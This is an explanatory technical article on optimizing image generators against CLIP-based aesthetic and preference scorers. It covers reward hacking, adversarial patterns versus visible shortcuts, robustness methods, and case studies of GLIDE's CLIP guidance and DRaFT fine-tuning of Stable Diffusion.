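# Optimizing image generators against aesthetic and CLIP scorers, robust and non-robust

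## Image scorers, score gradients and adversarial robustness

An image scorer is a neural network that takes an image, sometimes with a text, and returns a number estimating how attractive people would find the image, how well it matches the text, or some mixture of both. Developers of image generators use scorers to filter training data and to compare models. They also change the generator, or the image itself, to raise the score.

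Optimizing an image generator against a scorer often raises the score while making the images worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the case where optimizing an imperfect proxy for a goal worsens performance on the goal. Here the proxy is the score, and the goal is an image that people like or that fits their request. The optimizer may have found a fine pixel pattern that raises the score but means nothing to a viewer, or steered towards a recognizable style or subject that the scorer overrates. Methods from research on adversarial robustness, the resistance of neural networks to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs, can make a scorer less sensitive to meaningless pixel patterns. Several groups have tested whether these more robust scorers make better optimization targets.

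### CLIP and the scorers that build on it

Many image scorers start from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million images and the texts that went with them on the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, a linear projection maps both lists to vectors of the same length, and a last step scales every vector to length 1. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, which for vectors of length 1 equals the cosine of the angle between them:

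s(x, t) = image vector of x · text vector of t

To train the encoders, the researchers drew batches of 32,768 image–text pairs and computed the similarity of every image in the batch with every text. They adjusted the weights to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the rest. CLIP similarity therefore measures how well a text fits an image compared with other texts from the internet. Nobody rated the images for quality. The training also placed no constraint on the scores of inputs unlike anything people put online, and an optimizer can search among those inputs.

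The non-profit organisation LAION built its aesthetic predictor on top of CLIP's image vectors. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes how the team predicted people's answers to the question of how much they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings covered AI-generated pictures (176,000 ratings), 15,000 logos and a collection of 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site. The team tried several non-linear networks, some with slightly lower errors, but chose a linear model because its ranking looked best to them. The code survives in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, where five linear layers follow one another and the non-linear functions between them are commented out. A chain of linear layers collapses into one, so the whole predictor amounts to

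a(x) = w · (image vector of x) + b

with one fixed direction w in CLIP's image space. No text enters the formula, so the predictor gives a handsome picture of the wrong thing the same score as a handsome picture of the right one. It has had a large influence all the same: the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, trained on images that the predictor had scored at 5 or higher.

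Preference scorers learn from choices between images that share a prompt. For HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired 57 contractors and collected 798,090 choices, of which 645,090 served for training. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model (ViT-H/14) from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned a CLIP model of the same type on 583,747 examples from a web app, whose users typed their own prompts and picked the image they preferred. Both scorers keep CLIP's dot product, multiplied by a learned constant. In training, the loss for each pair is

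loss = log(1 + exp(s(rejected image) − s(chosen image)))

which shrinks as the chosen image pulls ahead. (PickScore's training also handles ties, by asking for equal scores.) Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, used the same loss on a dataset of 136,892 comparisons but a different base: BLIP, another vision-language model, whose image and text features they combined and passed to a small network that outputs the score. In all three cases only differences between scores matter, and the zero point is arbitrary.

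The table shows the percentage of human choices that each scorer predicts correctly. Wu and colleagues measured the first two columns of results, and Kirstain and colleagues measured the last. In the last column, ties count and guessing scores 56.8%.

| Scorer | Builds on | HPSv2 test set | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 65.1 | 57.1 | 60.8 |
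| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.8 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 74.0 | 65.1 | 61.1 |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 79.8 | 62.9 | 70.5 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 83.3 | 65.7 | – |
| Another person | – | 78.1 | 65.3 | 68.0 |

The best scorers predict a person's choice at least about as well as another person does. The aesthetic predictor does well on the HPSv2 test set even though it doesn't use the prompt, probably because many of the pairs compare an image from a strong generator with one from a weak generator. On Pick-a-Pic it does no better than chance. All of these figures are for images generated in the ordinary way. An optimizer searches for whatever images score highest, and a scorer's accuracy on ordinary pairs is only weak evidence of how well it will judge those images.

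*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) still uses PickScore as a training reward, alongside a newer preference model trained on about 5 million votes, and adds a separate penalty for reward hacking.

### Three ways to optimize against a scorer

Every scorer above is differentiable, so one can compute its score gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each colour value in the image increases. The most direct use of the gradient is to change the pixels. One starts from any image, adds a small multiple of the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats. This uses no generator, and nothing keeps the result looking like a picture.

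Most of the other experiments involve diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Their developers add random noise to training images and train a network, the denoiser, to predict the noise. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, set out the sampling procedure as follows. It begins with pure noise. At step t the denoiser takes the current noisy image xₜ and the prompt and predicts the noise n in it. Subtracting that noise gives an estimate of the finished image,

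x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜ n) / aₜ

where aₜ and bₜ are fixed numbers for the amount of image and the amount of noise at that step. The sampler then mixes the estimate with a little less noise than before,

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁ x̂₀ + bₜ₋₁ n

and goes on to the next step. After 50 steps or so no noise remains. Stable Diffusion runs this loop on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

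Guidance adds a score gradient to each sampling step to move the image slightly towards a higher score, without changing the denoiser's weights. Most scorers are trained only on clean images, but the intermediate images are noisy. One can either train a scorer on noisy images or apply an ordinary scorer to x̂₀, the estimate of the clean image, which is blurry in the early steps.

Reward fine-tuning changes the denoiser's weights θ, so that the generator produces higher-scoring images from then on without further help. The objective is the average score over prompts and starting noise:

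J(θ) = E[ score(image sampled with weights θ) ]

One way to raise J is to use the chain rule to carry the score gradient from the pixels back through the sampling steps to the generator's weights. Clark and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion and saw the images first improve and then collapse into near-copies of one another. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which generates a batch of images, scores them and makes the sampling steps behind the high scores more likely, without needing the score gradient. Gradient fine-tuning passes the scorer's pixel-level sensitivities directly to the generator, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the generator already produces occasionally. Meaningless patterns should therefore appear sooner under gradient methods, while styles the scorer overrates should appear under both.

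### Adversarial examples in a linear scorer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a deliberately chosen direction, so that a network's output changes a great deal. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is the adding-up of very many tiny effects. A linear scorer is enough to show it. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the colour values,

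s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes n = 150,528. The colour values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores them in steps of 1/255. Let the average absolute weight be 0.001. Now raise every value with a positive weight by one step and lower every value with a negative weight by one step. Each change adds a little to the score, and none cancels another:

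150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

No colour value has changed by more than the smallest step the file can record, and the picture looks the same. If this scorer used the LAION predictor's scale, an image that scored 6.0 would now score 6.59. About 12 million images in LAION's collection score 6 or higher, but only 625,000 score 6.5 or higher.

The change has such a large effect only because of its direction. If the signs are random and the weights are all of equal size, a change of the same magnitude typically moves the score by about 0.0015, nearly 400 times less. That is why a chosen pattern disturbs a scorer when camera noise of the same strength does not.

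For a real network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the training loss in place of the weights. They kept only the sign of each entry and moved every colour value by a small amount in that direction. A single step of about 1/255 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a picture. Optimizing pixels against a scorer uses nearly the same calculation to get a better picture. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) treat reward hacking in reward fine-tuning as a form of adversarial attack.

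### Adversarial training, smoothing and aligned gradients

The standard defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimization with a maximization inside:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for the correct answer and L for the loss, which measures the size of the error. The set S contains the permitted changes δ. It may limit each colour value to a small change, or it may limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. The one-step change in the linear example has a length of about 1.52. In practice, each round of training starts with projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss and returns to S whenever a step leaves it. An ordinary training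 update then adjusts the weights using the altered image and the original correct answer. For a scorer, the correct answer can be a human rating, a human choice or the matching caption.

In the linear case, the worst permitted change moves the score by the step size times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the 0.59 computed above. Adversarial training adds that amount to the loss, so the training keeps a weight only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the vulnerability. Adversarial training protects only against changes inside S, and even there the protection is incomplete. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

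Randomized smoothing takes an existing network f and averages its output over many noisy copies of the input:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ], with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a version that returns the most frequent class among the noisy copies, and proved that no change shorter than a certain length can alter it. If the top class comes up with probability p and the runner-up with probability q, that length is

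R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. More noise gives a longer guaranteed distance and a less accurate classifier. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

Smoothing does not change the linear scorer's output, because the noise averages to zero, so the invisible change still adds 0.59. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for linear classifiers. Averaging removes sensitivities that vary from one nearby image to the next, but not a slope that points the same way everywhere. Adversarial training acts on both kinds of sensitivity, but it requires new training.

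Robust networks also have gradients that look different. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) describes a test that changes an image step by step along the gradient that raises the score of some class. The image turns grainy with an ordinary classifier but comes to resemble the class with an adversarially trained one. Gradients that produce this resemblance are called perceptually aligned, and other researchers had already used them to generate images from a robust classifier alone. Kaur and colleagues found that smoothed classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients too, although the synthesized images often lacked overall coherence. For example, a solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes.

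The link between robustness and perceptually aligned gradients seems to run in both directions. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly for aligned gradients and found that they became markedly more resistant to attack. A plausible reason is that once tiny scattered changes can no longer add up to a large effect, the score responds mainly to large, coherent changes, which people can recognize. For optimizing images, this response to recognizable changes matters more than resistance to attackers.

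### Adversarial patterns and visible shortcuts

An adversarial pattern is a change that raises the score but shows a human viewer nothing meaningful. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) computed the gradient of ordinary CLIP similarity between photographs and a given text and found blocky noise with no visible relation to the text. It also quotes the CLIPDraw paper, which describes a program that draws by maximizing CLIP similarity and warns that such optimization often yields images that satisfy the numerical objective but are "unrecognizable to humans".

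A visible shortcut is a recognizable style, subject or layout that the scorer rates higher than people do. The LAION predictor's scores vary widely by subject and style, which leaves plenty of room for such shortcuts. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used it to score 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Cityscapes had a median score of 5.97, and 539 of the 4,602 reached 6.5. Abstract paintings had a median of 4.94, and none of the 4,968 reached 6. Of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or more, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. A generator that turned every request into a street at dusk would score well on this predictor, and anyone looking at its images could spot the shortcut.

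Adversarial training does not target such a preference. It trains the scorer to give the same score to an image and a slightly altered copy, and a cityscape differs from an abstract painting by much more than a slight alteration. The preference may even accurately reflect the tastes of the people who supplied the ratings, whom Taylor and colleagues identify mainly as English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. In that case the remedy is different ratings, or a scorer that also checks whether the image matches the request. Preference scorers have similar biases. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that they tend to over-emphasize features such as bright lighting, high contrast, sharp details and human-centred compositions.

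### FID and held-out scorers

Since the optimized score cannot show whether the images improved, researchers need other measures. A common one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An Inception network, an image classifier, turns every image into a vector of features. One then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set:

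FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, and two sets with identical means and covariances have an FID of zero. Because the features do not come from CLIP, FID is a fairly independent check, and it can detect a loss of variety that scores for single images would miss. But it does not take the prompts into account, and it correlates poorly with human preferences. When Kirstain and colleagues compared nine generators on captions of everyday photographs, the FID ranking had a correlation of −0.900 with the human ranking, against 0.917 for PickScore. Xu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.09 between FID and human rankings across six generators. This is partly because people often like vivid, stylized images that lie further from the average photograph. A rise in FID after fine-tuning may therefore reflect either damage or the change of style that the developer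 wanted.

The other usual check is a held-out scorer, one not used in the optimization. Such scorers are often less independent than they look. HPSv2 and PickScore both start from an OpenCLIP model of the same type and learn from similar kinds of choices. Separately trained CLIP models are also connected. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter the two billion image–text pairs in LAION-2B, which ties OpenCLIP closely to the original. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, and scorers that learned from similar people and pictures are likely to overrate similar styles. Kim and Sim use PickScore and ImageReward as stand-ins for human preference while optimizing HPSv2, and they accept that this works only if the scorers have different weaknesses.

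A held-out score is therefore more informative when it falls than when it rises. If HPSv2 rises while PickScore and ImageReward fall, the optimizer has almost certainly exploited something peculiar to HPSv2. If all three rise, the images may be better, or they may share a flaw that none of the scorers penalizes, and human raters have to determine which.

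## CLIP guidance in GLIDE: higher CLIP scores, worse human ratings

GLIDE, a text-to-image diffusion model from OpenAI, provided an early measured case of an image scorer disagreeing with human raters. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) steered the model towards captions in two ways, using either the gradient of a CLIP model's score or a technique that needs no outside scorer. Images steered by CLIP had higher CLIP similarity to their captions, but human raters preferred the images made with the other technique.

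### Guidance with and without CLIP

GLIDE generates an image of 64 × 64 pixels with a network of 3.5 billion parameters, and another diffusion model enlarges it to 256 × 256. At each sampling step the denoiser takes the noisy image xₜ and computes a mean μ and a variance Σ. The sampler then draws the next, slightly less noisy image from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. CLIP guidance moves the mean before the draw. It computes the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the noisy image and the caption, takes the gradient with respect to the image, and adds a multiple of it:

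guided μ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ₓ(image vector of xₜ · text vector of caption)

The number s is the guidance scale. The factor Σ makes the shifts large early in sampling, when the image is mostly noise, and small towards the end.

Nichol and colleagues suspected that the public CLIP models, which were trained on clean images, give poor gradients for partly denoised ones. They therefore trained their own "noised" CLIP models, using the original CLIP objective of matching images with captions but giving the image encoder noisy images and the step number. Others had guided diffusion models with public CLIP models, but usually needed random distortions of the image and extra loss terms to get recognizable results. Nichol and colleagues compared a popular program that did this with a small noised CLIP model, and judged the noised model's images to be as good or better, even without the distortions and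 extra loss terms.

Classifier-free guidance uses only the generator. The team fine-tuned GLIDE with 20% of the captions blanked out, so that it could predict the noise with or without a caption. During sampling it makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

n = n(no caption) + s · (n(caption) − n(no caption))

Setting s = 1 gives ordinary sampling, and s = 3 triples the caption's influence. The difference between the predictions points towards images to which the generator assigns a higher probability with the caption than without it. The generator thus replaces the separate scorer, whose errors the sampler could otherwise exploit.

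### The comparison

Nichol and colleagues generated 30,000 images from captions in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, at each of a range of guidance scales. Classifier-free guidance almost always gave better trade-offs than CLIP guidance on FID and other measures of realism and variety. But at the same FID, CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further.

The team then asked people to compare pairs of images at 256 × 256 pixels and choose either the more photorealistic one or the one that better matched the caption. A tie counted as half a win for each side. They used preliminary rounds of human ratings to pick the best guidance scale for each method, which was 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. In the final round, they collected 1,000 comparisons for each question. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players,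 in which only the differences between ratings matter.

| Elo rating for | Classifier-free guidance | CLIP guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | 82.7 | −73.2 | −88.6 |
| Caption match | 110.9 | 29.3 | −106.2 |

A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Classifier-free guidance should therefore beat CLIP guidance about 71% of the time on photorealism and 62% of the time on caption match. The caption result counts more against the CLIP score, because CLIP similarity is supposed to measure how well an image matches its caption.

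Human raters should still prefer CLIP guidance to unguided sampling about 69% of the time on caption match and 52% on photorealism, though the photorealism figure is too close to even to count as a difference with this many comparisons. The ratings therefore show that the CLIP score ranked the two guidance methods in the wrong order, favouring the one that had optimized a CLIP model, but they don't show that CLIP guidance made the images worse than unguided sampling would have.

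### Whether adversarial patterns explain the gap

Nichol and colleagues suggested that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score. (Classifier guidance may have the same problem when the evaluation metric relies on a classifier.) They used human ratings to check this, but the ratings show only that the score was misleading. A visible shortcut, such as exaggerating a detail from the caption, could also have raised the CLIP scores and lowered the human ratings.

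Adversarial patterns are easy to find in CLIP. In *FuseDream*, a system that searches for images with the GAN generator BigGAN, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) applied the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues to a photograph and obtained a nearly identical picture with a much higher CLIP score. They also started from a generated image of a dog and maximized its CLIP similarity to "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the dog only changed colour slightly. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) reports that after attacks that changed each colour value by at most 2/255, standard CLIP scored even noise images above the outputs of Imagic, a strong text-driven image editor.

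Two features of GLIDE's set-up make the explanation less certain. First, the images were guided by a larger ViT-L CLIP model trained on noisy images but scored by OpenAI's public ViT-B/16, so a pattern would have had to carry over from one model to the other, although the two shared much of their training data. Second, training on noisy images works somewhat like randomized smoothing. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, proved that if a loss never exceeds C in size, averaging it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ limits its slope to about 0.8 C/σ. The limit is 1.6 C at σ = 0.5 but 80 C at σ = 0.01. Smoothing therefore protects less in the last steps, when the sampler settles the fine detail, though GLIDE's shifts are also smallest there. Shen and colleagues also changed random backgrounds along the gradients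 of two classifiers for 1,000 steps. The classifier trained on noisy images produced something resembling the target class, but an ordinary one did not.

A direct test would have been to shift, crop or slightly blur the finished images and compute their CLIP scores again. Most of CLIP guidance's lead should have disappeared if it came from fine patterns, but not if it came from visible content. Another option was to score the images with a network unrelated to CLIP. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison for other generators, using MS-COCO captions. They gave CLIP and an older retrieval network one image and 100 captions at a time, and counted how often each picked the right caption.

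| Images | Correct according to CLIP | Correct according to the older network |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep, which optimizes CLIP similarity | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| DM-GAN, trained to do well on the older network | 65.5% | 91.9% |

Each generator's images score higher than real photographs on the scorer it optimized and much lower on the other. A scorer that rates generated images above real photographs has probably been over-optimized. But we can't tell from these figures whether the high scores come from adversarial patterns or visible shortcuts, because BigSleep's pictures often look strange to people too.

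### CLIPDraw and random views

A simple drawing program gives clearer evidence about meaningless patterns and a way to suppress them. Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *CLIPDraw*, optimized a set of coloured curves in place of pixels. The program scatters, for example, 256 random curves over a white background, each with a few control points, a thickness and a colour. It then repeats the following steps 250 times:

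1. Render the curves as an image, by a method that allows gradients to pass through.
2. Make eight copies, each with a random change of perspective and a random crop enlarged to full size.
3. Compute the CLIP similarity of every copy to the prompt and add up the results.
4. Move, thicken or recolour the curves along the gradient of the sum.

Without the random views, the program still reaches high scores, but people see nonsense instead of recognizable drawings. When Frans and colleagues kept the random views but optimized pixels, they got interesting textures without coherent shapes, so the random views were not enough by themselves.

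Ganz and Elad, who later replaced CLIP in this program with an adversarially trained version, measured how much the random views help with ordinary CLIP. They made drawings for 100 prompts and used two held-out CLIP models to match each drawing to its prompt. Without random views, the two models matched 1% and 2% of the drawings correctly, about what guessing would achieve. With random views, they matched 70% and 31%, and an aesthetic scorer's average rating rose from 3.70 to 4.14.

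In CLIPDraw, optimizing for one CLIP model's score gave near-chance results on two others, whereas CLIP guidance in GLIDE also raised the score of a second model. This suggests that GLIDE's guidance did more than exploit the quirks of one network. It may have produced a pattern that fools several related models, or visible content that they all overrate.

### Why many views help

A fine pattern raises the score because each of its pixels lines up with something the scorer is sensitive to. Cropping, tilting or enlarging the image breaks that alignment. To raise the average score across these views, a change has to work in most of them, and a recognizable cat does so much more easily than a scatter of pixels.

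Random views can remove a weakness that randomized smoothing leaves in place, as the linear scorer from the introduction shows. An invisible change of one colour step raised its score by 0.59. Suppose that all weights are equally large but neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, and that the optimizer averages the score over eight copies of the image, each shifted by a different amount. Each pixel's effect on the average score then depends on the mean of eight unrelated weights, which partly cancel and leave on average 27% of their former size. The best invisible change now raises the average score by only 0.16, and drawing new shifts at every step reduces the lasting effect further. A change that relies on weights with the same sign over a wide area, such as darkening the sky, keeps nearly its full effect.

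*VQGAN-CLIP* (2022), which describes another generator steered by CLIP, notes that averaging over many altered copies of an image also makes each update steadier, because the gradient from a single image is very noisy.

The remedy also helps with diffusion models. Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried (2022), in *Blended Diffusion for Text-driven Editing of Natural Images*, used ordinary CLIP to edit a marked region of a photograph, and often saw the CLIP loss fall without the intended change appearing. To address this, they estimated the clean image at each step, made several copies with different perspectives, and averaged the CLIP gradients over the copies. With the same random seeds, edits made this way looked more natural and fitted their surroundings better than edits made from a single view, although the evidence for this is a set of example images.

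Liu and colleagues reran their dog-to-cat experiment with a score averaged over random shifts, sizes, colours and cut-out patches, and the dog soon became a white cat. The ordinary CLIP score rose by about as much as before, so the earlier, meaningless solution was easier to reach but did not score higher. Their full system got 98.5% of captions right according to CLIP and 66.1% according to the older network, close to the 68.6% for real photographs. Part of the gain over BigSleep may come from the system's better choice of starting images.

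Random views do not remove the problem completely. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes optimizing pixels against ordinary CLIP with 32 views per step. The images became interpretable but contained much more fine-grained noise than those optimized against robust CLIP models. Shen and colleagues, who used ten random transformations to guide diffusion models, concluded that training is necessary to fully eliminate adversarial gradients.

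### Written words and oversaturated colours

Cropping and tilting do not remove visible shortcuts. CLIP recognizes written words, so a drawing that contains the words of the prompt scores well from almost any angle. For "Yeti taking a selfie", CLIPDraw put letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner, and for a hashtag it wrote the word "hashtag" repeatedly. Frans and colleagues reduced the writing in the hashtag drawing by subtracting a fraction of its similarity to "Words and text", but found that such negative prompts often had little effect. Avrahami and colleagues had the same problem in a photograph. Given the prompt "rubber toy", their system once produced a sign with the word "rubber" on it.

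Classifier-free guidance does not use a scorer, but it can also raise scores while making images worse. A high guidance scale makes colours garish, and several scorers rate the resulting images higher. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that raising the scale from 5.5 to 20 in Stable Diffusion XL increased the HPSv2 score of an image of an astronaut on a horse from 31.45 to 32.60, although the image deteriorated. Over 100 prompts, higher scales increased HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIP similarity scores, but not PickScore or LAION aesthetic scores. Nichol and colleagues avoided this problem by using human ratings to choose the scale.

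*Guidance Matters* introduces a guidance method that was not expected to improve the images, to show how easily the bias can be mistaken for progress. Its images got higher HPSv2 scores than those from standard classifier-free guidance on 67% of prompts from the HPSv2 dataset. That figure fell to 47% when the scale of the standard method was raised to match the new method's effective strength. A method designed to prevent oversaturation won only 18% of its comparisons with standard guidance.

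## Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on an aesthetic predictor: DRaFT

Reward fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, so a flaw in the scorer can spoil every later image, whereas CLIP guidance affects one image at a time. In 2023, Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind used their method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score higher on the LAION aesthetic predictor. DRaFT raised the score much faster than the reinforcement learning methods of the time. Newer generators have since appeared, but researchers were still re-running DRaFT and a similar method, AlignProp, in 2026.

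### Carrying the score gradient back to the weights

To raise the average score, each training step generates a few images, scores them and computes how the score would change with each of the generator's weights. The sampler adds no fresh noise after the start, so the finished image depends only on the starting noise, the prompt and the weights, and the chain rule applies from end to end. The denoiser runs 50 times with the same weights, and each run contributes a term:

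∂r/∂θ = Σₜ (∂r/∂x₀) · (∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁) · (∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ), for t = 1 to 50

Here r is the score, x₀ is the finished image and xₜ₋₁ is the image after step t. The last factor measures how the weights affect xₜ₋₁. The middle factor measures how much that effect grows or shrinks over the remaining t − 1 steps. The first factor is the score gradient, which also passes through Stable Diffusion's decoder.

Storing every intermediate value of 50 denoiser runs would take too much memory. Clark and colleagues therefore kept only the input to each step and recomputed the rest when they needed it. They also used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a layer's original weights W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

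output = W₀x + BAx

Training changes only A and B. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ has a million entries. The aesthetic experiment uses an inner dimension of 8, so A and B together have 16,000.

The DRaFT-K variant keeps only the terms for the last K steps, and DRaFT-1 keeps only the term for the final step. DRaFT-LV extends DRaFT-1 by adding fresh noise to the finished image twice, denoising each noisy copy in one step, and adding the resulting gradients to the original gradient. This gives a steadier gradient and makes learning about twice as fast, with about 10% more computation.

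Keeping only one of the 50 terms does not give the true gradient of the average score, but it works better. The table shows the average HPSv2 score on test prompts after 10,000 steps of training on HPSv2.

| Sampling steps in the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2695 |
| All 50 | 0.3033 |
| Last 30 | 0.3116 |
| Last 10 | 0.3431 |
| Last 5 | 0.3500 |
| Last 1 | 0.3467 |
| Last 1, with DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

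The likely reason is that gradients explode as K grows. Suppose each sampling step enlarges a small change in its input by 10%. The middle factor is then 1 for the final step, 2.4 for the tenth step from the end and 107 for the first step. The early steps dominate the sum, and small differences in the starting noise can change the total greatly. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's length grew with K, and that beyond K = 30 its direction was nearly perpendicular to the DRaFT-1 gradient. Limiting the gradient's length improved training with K = 50 but did not close the gap, and made almost no difference with K = 1.

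Training with a gradient from only the final sampling step still affects all 50 steps, because they share the same weights. When Clark and colleagues switched on the LoRA weights for only the last few steps, the images barely changed. The adapted weights had to run for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference.

### The aesthetic experiment

The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. Training ran for 2,000 steps with four images per step, and took about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPU chips.

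Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that Black and colleagues had published a few months earlier. DDPO uses a sampler that draws each new image from a normal distribution, so every step has a probability density p. In its simplest form, it moves the weights in the direction

E[ r(x₀) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt) ]

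which makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. In practice DDPO first subtracts the average score for the prompt, so that steps leading to below-average images become less probable. It needs no score gradient, but it learns only one number from each image, whereas a score gradient shows how to change every part of the image.

DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images, a result its developers supplied after correcting a bug in their original experiment. DRaFT maximized the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster. With every fine-tuning method they compared, Clark and colleagues saw the images improve at first and then collapse into very similar high-scoring ones.

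### A repeated style rather than noise

The failures in the aesthetic experiments look like a repeated style rather than adversarial noise. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes them in the most detail. It compares copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned with different methods, each at an aesthetic score of about 7. AlignProp, which backpropagates the score through the sampler as DRaFT does, produced all its images in one painting style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". The aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input, so a background that doesn't suit the prompt doesn't lower the score.

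This is a little surprising for AlignProp, because gradient methods should find meaningless patterns sooner than reinforcement learning does. But at this score, both methods had found a visible shortcut.

Training on preference scorers also produced recognizable styles. Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic. A copy trained on HPSv2 with only the 45 animal prompts applied the same style to other subjects. A copy trained on a mixture of scorers sometimes made detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

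The HPSv2 scores suggest over-optimization. The best generator compared without reward fine-tuning scored 0.2786, only 0.009 above Stable Diffusion 1.4. DRaFT-LV gained 0.084, about nine times as much, but the images probably did not improve in proportion. Training on PickScore with DRaFT-1 raised the HPSv2 score to 0.2875, about a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. Some of what the generator learned therefore raised both scores, but much of the HPSv2 gain came from changes that training on PickScore did not produce.

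Clark and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator against ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier with no adversarial training. The prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the reward rose with the classifier's confidence that the image showed a cat. The fine-tuned generator made animals that mostly kept their own shape but gained cat-like textures, even though changes too small to see can easily fool a classifier like this. Clark and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier relies heavily on texture. The evidence is a handful of example images, but it suggests that fine-tuning a generator against a non-robust scorer doesn't have to produce meaningless patterns.

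Noise did appear in some related experiments, though not always because of reward hacking. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, trained DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts, and some of its images turned into meaningless noise. But its average HPSv2 score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.2685 to 0.2464, so the noise was not earning high scores. The training had become unstable, probably because each prompt came up only about five times, too few to estimate its average score. Other researchers had seen a more worrying, fine-grained noise when they used a score gradient while training a fast generator to imitate a slower one. Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, looked for this noise but did not see it when they fine-tuned a fast generator on ImageReward's gradient after the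 imitation training had finished.

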